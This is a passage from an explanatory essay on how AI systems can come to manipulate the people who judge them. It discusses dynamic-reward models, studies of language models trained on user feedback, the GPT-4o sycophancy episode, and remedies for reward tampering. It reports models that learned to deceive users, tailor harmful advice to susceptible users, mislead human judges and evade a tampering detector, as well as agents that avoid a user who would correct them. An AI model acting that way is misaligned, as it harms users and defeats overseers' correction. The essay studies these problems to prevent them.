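People change their minds, which gives the robot a reason for lasting uncertainty that avoids this dilemma. Suppose that what the person wants drifts each month, adding 0.1 to the variance of the robot's estimate, and that the robot gets one observation a month, as noisy as its initial estimate. Then $\sigma$ never falls below about 0.5, and is about 0.61 just before each new observation. With $\mu = 0.5$, asking at that point is worth about 0.07, compared with 0.0004 at $\sigma = 0.2$. The robot has a reason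 to keep asking for as long as it believes that people change, though it would ask only about the changes that its designer had thought to include.

### Can a model's judgment be the person's judgment?

On one view, a learned model can take the human's place if the person relies on it, trusts it and can correct it, much as a customer might rely on Clark and Chalmers's waiter. The model may even represent the person better than their own quick answer does. If approval means Hugh's considered rating, as Christiano proposed, a good model might come closer to that rating than what Hugh says when he is tired.

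The opposing view starts from the test for a constitutive role. The predictor trained on Hugh's old ratings failed that test, regardless of how well it agreed with him in the past, and a system that keeps using it will act on a preference he has given up.

For an objective used in training, the second view seems right unless the person can overrule the score and the correction changes the next round of training. In that case, the person's judgment still defines success, but after a delay. This exception doesn't cover a reward model that nobody retrains, because the person's corrections never change it.

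The person also has to see the cases where the model's scores don't match their judgment, and a sample of ordinary outputs may not include those cases. In the three-answer example, the bad answer makes up 2% of what the system produces before optimization and 87% of what it selects from 100 attempts. To check whether the model still matches the person's judgment, a developer should therefore show the person what the system selects after optimization, especially the highest-scoring answers.

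## When the system changes the person who judges it

Comparing a model's scores with a person's judgment shows whether the two agree, but not which of them has changed. If a system spends a month persuading a reader that slanted summaries are the honest ones, the reader's marks may come to match the model's scores perfectly. An assistance game rules this out by assuming that what the person wants stays fixed.

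Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, or DR-MDP, consists of:

- a set of states of the world, $s$
- a set of *cognitive states* for the person, $\theta$, which cover anything that affects how they evaluate the system, such as preferences, beliefs and moods
- a set of actions for the system, $a$
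- a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person's next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
- a reward function $R_\theta$ for each cognitive state

A single action can therefore change both the world and the person who evaluates the action. In an ordinary decision process, the reward function determines which policy is best. In a DR-MDP, the person's different reward functions may favour different policies, so the designer has to decide which reward function counts.

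### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his usual self. The two versions of Bob give these rewards:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's usual self | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

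Bob's usual self objects to the theories even for times when he would have come to enjoy them, while the conspiracy theorist wants them even for times when he would have lost interest.

Suppose the designer scores each step by Bob's cognitive state at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call *real-time reward*. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times in a row, his usual self judges the first step and the conspiracy theorist judges the other two:

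$$-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$$

Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30, at 10 per step. Influencing Bob earns more, so the best policy is to change him. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and doing nothing earns 20, so the system leaves him alone. Recommender systems that maximize a user's total clicks have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

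Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person who has two possible cognitive states and can't return from the second. If the system can earn a higher average reward in the second state than in the first, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

A defender of real-time reward could say that the sum is right, and that if Bob really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have rated it lower than −100. His usual self would have to rate the first step below −170 to make doing nothing the better choice when three steps count, and below −8,900 when 100 do. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. The sum also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both versions of Bob, which economists and philosophers have long disputed.

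Bob passes both halves of the test for being part of an objective. His judgment responds so readily to what the system does that the system can choose what he concludes. Making human judgment constitutive of an objective therefore doesn't protect that judgment, and in this case it gives the system a reason to change it.

### Locking in the first judgment

A designer could instead use what Carroll and colleagues call *initial reward*, which scores every step by Bob's cognitive state at the start. If Bob starts as his usual self, showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −300, so the system does nothing.

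But Bob may already be a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. The system then scores 100 each time it shows him more conspiracy content. If he recovers and asks it to stop, it will change him back, because the score still depends only on the preferences he had as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Retraining the reward model periodically may not help, because if Bob is still a conspiracy theorist, he will give the same ratings as before.

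Scoring by the initial judgment can also encourage a system to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant scored by that ambition pushes him into writing poetry and keeps him at it. Once he is a poet, he hates it and would rate every further step at −10.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

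Treating Bob's cognitive state as one more fact about the world, and writing a single reward function that depends on it, doesn't avoid the problem. The designer still has to decide which Bob evaluates each step, and the most obvious choice is real-time reward again. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximize:

| Definition | Who evaluates each step | Best policy for Bob | Main weakness |
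|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence, over three or more steps | Encourages changing people into more generous judges |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence, even over one step | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Locks in the starting judgment |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Nothing | Still pushes the poet into poetry, and gives up on helping people change for the better |
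| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they change over time | Nothing | Rules out good influence as well as bad |
| Myopic reward | The person now, with later steps ignored | Nothing, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Misses delayed harm, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Depends on the version | Somebody has to choose |
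| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Nothing | One version's objection can block an action |

Final reward has some appeal, since people often understand an experience better afterwards. But if the system shows Bob conspiracy theories once, the conspiracy theorist he becomes rates that step 100, while his usual self would have rated doing nothing only 10. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human comparisons most resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

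Myopic reward protects Bob's usual self but fails on clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned with the site. A system with a one-step horizon will choose that headline because it counts only the click, while one with a longer horizon also counts the lost trust. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. A short horizon removes some incentives to influence people, but it also leaves the later harm from other kinds of influence out of the reward.

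ParetoUD first requires a policy to meet *unambiguous desirability* (UD), which means that every version of the person likes the policy at least as much as having the system do nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. A language tutor would pass if the student were glad of the lessons both as a beginner and as a fluent speaker. In Bob's case only inaction passes, since his two versions disagree about everything else. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when no useful action passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

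The trade-off seems hard to avoid. If one version of the person can outvote the others, the system may gain by turning the person into that version or keeping them that way. If every version has a veto, or the system is not allowed to influence the person at all, it can do very little. The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each definition can fail but not how often it would. But they also assume that the designer knows exactly how the person would judge everything in every cognitive state, and real designers know much less.

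### Models trained on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would learn to influence users to get better ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users and was then trained with the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round.

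The team tried four kinds of conversation, and the model learned harmful behaviour in all of them within a few rounds:

- When users described a temptation such as drug use to a therapy chatbot, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, which users couldn't see, it learned to say that the booking had gone through.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
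- When users asked political questions, it learned to agree with their views, however extreme.

Not everyone rewards a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding it. The model learned to recognize those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them to use drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose each user scores the reply they like 1 and the other 0. Honest advice for everyone earns 0.98 on average and encouragement for everyone earns 0.02, but encouraging only the 2% and advising the rest honestly earns 1. The gain over honest advice for everyone is small, but the reward includes no penalty to offset it.

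This also made the behaviour hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

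Williams and colleagues used simulated users, partly for ethical reasons, and designed them to reward bad behaviour. The experiment is therefore evidence of what training does when such users exist, but not of how many there are. The therapy chatbot also exploited wishes that users already had. In the advice task, which was the closest match to Bob's case, users who took up the harmful activity enjoyed it and gave higher ratings later in the same conversation. The team acknowledged that this setup was unrealistic. Training became unstable when they tried it over as many as ten steps, so the study provides little evidence about slow changes in people.

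### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did use real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw 250 questions per task and didn't know whether an output came from a model before or after training.

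The training reward for the reading task came from either a general reward model based on people's choices between chatbot answers or a specific one based on judgments of similar arguments. For programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
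|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. The trained models gave more coherent arguments for wrong answers, sometimes with invented statistics. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. It was enough for these models to give the judges false beliefs about the answer, without changing what the judges valued.

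Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that much of the result may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the reading task, passages averaged about 5,000 tokens but were cut to about 482 for training. The model usually couldn't have found the answer, and the reward model couldn't see the passage at all, so training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded. When the researchers fixed this for the general reward, correctness rose along with the reward.

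They did not repeat the tests with human judges. Wen and colleagues replied that cutting off long texts is common in practice, and that real judges often can't check long documents either. A milder version of the issue affected about 30% of the problem descriptions in the programming task. So the human data still show that people can be worse at judging a model trained this way, but the reading results are poor evidence that ordinary, well-built training has this effect.

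### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This behaviour is known as *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

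The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Because the changes were made together, we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

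Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which specifically measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. User approval was both part of the training reward and a test of the result, and such a test is bad at catching a model that has learned to win approval.

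### What flattery does to judgment

A flattering chatbot is more worrying because it can change people's judgment. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three experiments with 2,405 people. They first compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. In a set of disputes from an online forum where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

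In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. Afterwards, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point (25%) higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In another experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

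Participants also rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. Training a chatbot on those ratings would produce more of the flattery that had distorted the participants' view of their own conflicts.

These effects may be larger than those of flattery alone, because the other chatbot criticized people instead of staying neutral. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as agreement. The experiment also measured people's intentions right after one conversation, so we can't tell whether their judgment changed permanently.

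Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar effects in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated tool rated whether each conversation could lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that conflicted with their values. The most common severe risk, false beliefs, came up in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

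In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' theories that somebody was persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word. Some of these users later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Usually the researchers could see only the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely includes what the user did next.

Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes showed the same preference. The share of rated conversations with this potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though possibly because different people were leaving ratings. Sharma and colleagues add that users may like to defer to someone else, which isn't always bad for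 them.

### Teaching and manipulation

A good teacher also changes how students judge things, including the teacher's own lessons. *Manipulation* here means raising the score by changing the judge, or what the judge believes, instead of improving what is judged. The booking assistant that lies about a failed booking is a clear case. But suppose a reader mistakenly marks down an accurate summary, and the system points to the passage in the article that supports the summary. The mark goes up and the summary stays the same, yet most people would call this an explanation, not manipulation.

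The difference is that the explanation leaves the reader with a more accurate belief, which they can check against the article. This criterion works when the dispute is about facts, but it helps less when the system changes what somebody values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could falsely tell them that the area is only scrubland, or it could pressure them into putting the economy before the environment. A survey of the land would expose the false claim, but there is no similar check for the pressure.

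Whether the person endorses the change may depend on when we ask. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She rates the nudge at −100 while she is tired and at 100 once she is energized. Her case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, so any definition based only on those must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of the nudge and object to what happened to Bob. Asking Bob and Diana doesn't distinguish the cases either, because both object beforehand and approve afterwards.

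They seem to differ in how the change happens. Diana knows what the trainer is doing and why, and she can ignore it. A designer could try to account for this by letting people rate the changes as well as the system's actions, which Carroll and colleagues suggest might capture personal autonomy better. But the conspiracy theorist may well be grateful to whoever convinced him, so the designer would still have to decide whether to use Bob's view of the change from before or after it happened.

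In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that leaving people's preferences alone isn't possible, because people form them partly through interaction. Even asking about a preference can change it. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than the equivalent death rate. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, as when schools teach fairness and health services discourage smoking. Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to influence people only in ways that leave their values coherent, well informed and endorsed on reflection, and that don't manipulate them. The last condition still needs a definition of manipulation.

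Sharma and colleagues are more cautious about values. They hold that people have to discover their own, and that a system that substitutes its own value judgments risks disempowering them, even if it is meant to help. Both views allow a chatbot to tell a smoker the facts about lung cancer. They may differ on a chatbot that tries to make the smoker care more about living to 80, especially if the smoker never asked for that.

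People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be deliberate. When Williams and colleagues let their trained therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their supposed benefit. That looks like intent, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply. The question matters less for someone designing an objective, because training rewards the higher-rated reply whether or not the system means to manipulate anyone.

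## Objectives that remove the reason to influence the judge

If training rewards a system for changing its judge, a designer can try to score the system so that changing the judge earns it nothing. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and a hypothetical example helps compare them.

Priya is writing a book, and an assistant comments on one chapter a day. She rates the comments out of 10. By her usual standards, honest comments deserve a 6 and flattery deserves a 4. But flattery charms her, so she adds 3 points to her rating the next day. An assistant trained on the sum of her ratings over three days will flatter her on the first two days and be honest on the last, because that scores $4 + 7 + 9 = 20$, while honest comments on all three days would score 18.

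### A shorter horizon

With a horizon of one day, the extra 3 points tomorrow don't count, so the assistant is honest. A discount factor below two thirds has the same effect, because flattery is worthwhile only if $3\gamma > 2$.

This works only because the flattery takes a day to charm her. If the flattery charmed her at once, it would get $4 + 3 = 7$ on the same day, and the one-day assistant would flatter her.

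Now suppose Priya sees through the flattery overnight and takes 5 points off any rating she gives the next day. The one-day assistant still flatters her, since it doesn't count the penalty. An assistant that looks two days ahead each morning doesn't flatter her, because flattery today would earn at most $7 + 2 = 9$ over the two days, while honesty earns at least 12.

Carroll and colleagues use three effects to explain why earlier papers disagreed about horizons. A shorter horizon stops a system from learning influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows. It also removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first and takes too long to make up the loss. But, as with clickbait, it hides later harm, so no single horizon is right for every kind of influence. Whether a one-step horizon works also depends on where the rating comes from. When MONA's designers based approval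 on a model's completed attempts, the hacking returned.

### Scoring the future by today's judgment

A designer can keep the long horizon and score the later steps by present standards, as Demski's observation-utility agents do. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *current reward function optimization*. With $S_t$ for the state at step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ for the reward function the agent has by then, an agent choosing at step $k$ maximizes

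$$\sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_k) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \sum_{t > k} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

By Priya's present standards, flattering her twice is worth $4 + 4 + 6 = 14$ over three days and honesty is worth 18, so the assistant is honest. It is also honest if flattery changes her standards immediately, because the objective uses the standards she had before she read the comments.

Priya's standards may still change for other reasons, and the assistant can either plan for this or ignore it. Suppose an editor is about to advise her to ask for harsher comments, which she would rate 3 today and 8 after the meeting. An assistant that plans for the change predicts that it will write harsh comments after the meeting. By her current standards, those are worth 3 points a day less than honest ones, so the assistant has a reason to keep her away from the editor.

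The alternative is an assistant that plans as if its current reward function would guide all its later actions, much as a safely interruptible agent plans as if nobody will interrupt it. The meeting then does not affect its plans, and afterwards it follows her new ratings.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a gridworld in which the agent starts with a reward for collecting rocks, although its user wants diamonds. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the mistake. An ordinary agent would alter its reward function to reward both, and then collect both. An agent that scores the future by its current reward function and plans for changes to that function would avoid the user and collect rocks. One that ignores future changes to the function has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. The choice is between an agent that protects its reward function,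 even from legitimate corrections, and one that leaves it open to both corrections and accidents.

The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function provably has no incentive to influence that function if the function scores only states of the world, not later versions of itself, and affects the world only through the agent's actions.

A computer program might meet the second condition, but a person doesn't, because people act on their opinions. Suppose Priya, once flattered, gives the assistant an easier chapter, and its comments on that chapter deserve a 9 even by today's standards. Flattering her would then earn $4 + 9 = 13$ over two days, versus 12 for honesty, so the assistant flatters her after all.

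Like approval-directed agents, the assistant would also need a learned model of Priya, because she can't rate thousands of imagined futures herself.

### Rating an action the system did not take

*Decoupled approval* keeps the person's actual rating but changes which action they rate. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the system draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks the person to rate the other. Training uses the rating to adjust only the rated action.

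Priya would therefore receive one set of comments and rate another. Suppose that the assistant sends her flattery with probability $p$, and that flattery works at once, adding 3 to whatever she rates. The average ratings are then

$$\text{honest: } 6 + 3p \qquad\qquad \text{flattery: } 4 + 3p$$

Honest comments lead by 2 for any value of $p$, so training favours them, whereas ordinary one-step training compares 6 with 7 and favours flattery. Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one version of their method, tampering does not change the average training update if it adds the same amount to every rating.

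This condition fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing actions*, which raise their own ratings. Suppose flattery persuades Priya that writers need flattery, so the 3 points apply only when she rates flattery. The averages are now 6 for honest comments and $4 + 3p$ for flattery. Training reduces the flattery if the assistant starts out flattering her less than two thirds of the time, and increases it if the assistant starts above two thirds. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough, but have not proved it.

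The experiment used a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collected apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
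| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback that the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval and a one-step horizon. Those agents threw a block only if they came across it on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. A second, Q-learning version of the method did less well, reducing tampering from 26% to 12%. The penalty failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which the detector often missed.

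These results are averages over two training runs, and a trained network gave the approval. Moving a block is very different from persuading a person, so the experiment is better evidence about tampering with equipment than about flattery. Decoupling makes a real rater's job harder, since Priya has to judge comments without seeing what they would have led to. But it keeps her actual judgment in the objective, while the other remedies generally replace it with a prediction.

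### Leaving out effects that pass through the person

Current reward function optimization failed on the easier chapter because Priya's opinion affected the world. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving out every benefit that reaches the score through her opinion, including any that comes from the opinion's effect on the world. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, and give political beliefs as a possible example.

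A *path-specific objective* scores an action by its effects along every causal path except those through the delicate part. The designer picks a default action $\bar a$ and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it, written $Z_{\bar a}$. The score of any action $a$ is then the utility it would bring if the delicate part developed that way regardless:

$$\text{score}(a) = U(a, Z_{\bar a})$$

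If the default is honest comments, the assistant has to calculate as if Priya were never charmed. Flattering her today is then worth $4 + 6 = 10$ over two days, less than the 12 for honesty. The easier chapter no longer counts, because Priya would not have handed it over if she had not been charmed.

In the paper's example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long path is worth 1 and taking the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water. The path-specific agent calculates as if the person will stay where they are, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short path.

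Farquhar and colleagues show that several other remedies, including decoupled approval and current reward function optimization, are special cases of their method that differ in how they fill in the delicate part. The general version is demanding because the designer has to draw the causal diagram correctly and make an ethical choice about what counts as delicate. When effects unfold over several steps, no experiment can measure the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so the designer needs a simulation or an approximation. In Priya's case, the designer again needs a model of what she would have thought.

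### Learners that choose what to be taught

Some systems learn what a person wants while acting on what they have learned. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) describe a child who will adopt whatever career goal a parent recommends. Banking is easy and gives a reward of 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is hard and gives a reward of only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

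A child who maximizes the reward from whichever goal it ends up with will ask the mother, who will teach it the easier goal, even if asking her carries a 1-point penalty. It would still get $10 - 1 = 9$, compared with 1 after asking the father. But the penalty makes asking her worse for both goals, since a future banker gets 9 instead of 10 and a future doctor gets 0 instead of 1.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent expects to learn, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever it does. With $h$ for a complete history of actions and observations, this means that

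$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. The process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment $\mu$, which the agent's experience merely reveals:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

If the parents always agree, for example, asking either one only reveals which answer was right all along.

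Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still give the agent a reason to influence it. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if it wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. The chance that its reward will depend on white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

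An agent can also rig its learning process by avoiding the information it is supposed to learn from. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. The agent could ask either parent which goal to pursue, but when both would have said "doctor", it asked neither. Until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it valued going straight for the money at 4.9, even though this earned −0.1 when scored on the goal of becoming a doctor.

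Their remedy is to use the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed plan. In their example, an agent told to maximize whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope within the next hour can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what people would have written had they never switched the agent on, nothing the agent writes changes its objective. In the grid, the fixed plan was to ask the mother, and the agent using the resulting reward function scored 0.9 by fetching the stethoscope.

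In Priya's case, this remedy uses the ratings she would have given if the assistant had always been honest, so the assistant stays honest. But the remedy can ignore something she has really learned. Suppose the assistant's comments on chapter three make her realize she needs help with structure. If the fixed plan is to say nothing, she would never have realized this under that plan, so the assistant disregards her request. Everitt and colleagues describe this weakness in general terms.

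Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge a wider conflict with live human judgment, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Making it uninfluenceable requires deciding a great deal in advance, which these schemes were supposed to avoid.

### Influence without an incentive

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that intentionally causing an outcome requires the same path of arrows as a control incentive. Cutting that path therefore rules out influence that is intended in the paper's sense, but the agent can still influence the judge as a side effect.

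Suppose the assistant can also write warm, honest comments, which deserve 6.5 by Priya's usual standards and happen to charm her. A path-specific assistant chooses them for the extra half point, and so charms her every day. That may be harmless, but Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the content that most interests someone also radicalizes them.

They measured such side effects in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Path-specific training slowed but didn't stop the change in their preferences, and it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more because they repeated the same topics.

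Path-specific objectives are therefore safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning unlikely to go wrong unless somebody tries to manipulate it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a part to a puzzle box that opens easily if you press the right spots but not if you fumble with it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face influence from many directions, but they know of no way to prove stability.

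A system with no incentive to influence its judge may also have no reason to help them. Suppose Priya wrongly thinks that a sound comment is mistaken and takes 2 points off. A short explanation would correct her, but she would take off half a point for the extra length. An assistant trained on her actual ratings would include the explanation and gain 1.5 points. A path-specific assistant that treats her beliefs as delicate must calculate as if the explanation won't change her mind, so it counts only the half-point loss and leaves the explanation out. It also has no reason to warn her about another chatbot's flattery. Similarly, the agent on its way to the ice cream would gain nothing by pulling the person out of the river.

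The designer could protect only Priya's values and let the assistant's effects on her factual beliefs count toward its objective. The assistant would then explain things to her, but it would also gain from giving her any false belief that raised its rating.

These objections seem to show that the remedies are incomplete but still useful. When influence raises the score, training reinforces more effective ways to influence people, and a more capable system will find better ones. Influence that arises as a side effect can be large, but training does not reward making it larger. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining decoupled approval with a detector, so that the system loses reward for tampering that the detector catches and gains nothing from the rest. For human judges, this would mean measuring how their opinions change, whether or not the objective rewards changing them.

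### Limits on how people change

Kanwal and Tran take this approach in Constructive Alignment. Their system maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being, within limits on how it may change them:

- Conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values must stay below a set level.
- The person must not regret the outcome too much when they look back on it.
- Their preferences must not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them.
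- Factual errors that shape their preferences must not grow, on average.
- When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limit on preference change has two parts. If $\Delta_t$ is the distance at time $t$ between the person's expected preferences under the system and under the baseline, then

$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ at every step, and } \ \sum_t \Delta_t \le B$$

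where $B$ is a total budget for influence. Suppose the baseline is honest comments, and the designer measures $\Delta_t$ by how many points Priya's ratings have shifted, with a limit of 1 on any day and 5 in total. Flattery shifts her ratings by 3, so it is ruled out. Milder praise that shifts them by 1 is allowed for five days. If such praise loses half a point today and gains 1 tomorrow, and the assistant's estimate of her well-being follows her ratings, it has a reason to use up the whole budget. This differs from a path-specific objective, which removes the incentive but ignores side effects. The budget leaves some incentive in place, but it also counts the charm of the warm comments.

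The limit on factual errors forbids the assistant from misleading Priya, and it allows but does not require the assistant to explain. The limit on regret protects her less because she, like Bob, may approve of the change once it has happened.

Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch without experiments, and they leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline for others to choose. They recognize that a baseline of no intervention would protect an existing addiction, and they suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor. In Priya's case, if the baseline were a human editor who flatters authors, the assistant could flatter her just as much without using any of its budget.

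## Keeping the human part working: lessons from cockpits, tools and automation

Even if a designer removes every incentive for Priya's assistant to flatter her, her ratings can become a poor measure of its comments if she gets tired, trusts it too much or forgets how to edit a chapter herself. Researchers have studied this problem for decades in aviation, industry and medicine, where a machine does much of the work and a person has to notice when it goes wrong.

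### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

Airliner wings suit fast flight. When the crew slows down to land, they extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing, to keep enough lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft gets too close to a stall, a sudden loss of lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set for every landing.

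Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, described how the two pilots of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 handle this. One pilot flies while the other runs the radio, the checklists and the aircraft's systems. They start 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when they have little else to do:

1. The pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, for example 121,600 pounds.
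2. That pilot opens a booklet of cards at the matching weight, 122,000 pounds, and puts it where both can see it. The card gives a minimum speed for each setting, such as 227 knots with everything retracted and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees, and a landing speed of 128.
3. The same pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them.
4. Each pilot slides small pointers, called speed bugs, to those speeds on the edge of their own airspeed dial.
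5. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the handle.
6. On the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with the other dial and with the card.

Hutchins concluded that the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, and that most of this memory is outside the pilots' heads. The bugs, which are markers on the airspeed dial, let pilots see whether the needle is close to a marker instead of recalling a number and comparing it with the dial. This makes the task easier without improving anyone's memory. A bug also stays in place when somebody interrupts the pilot.

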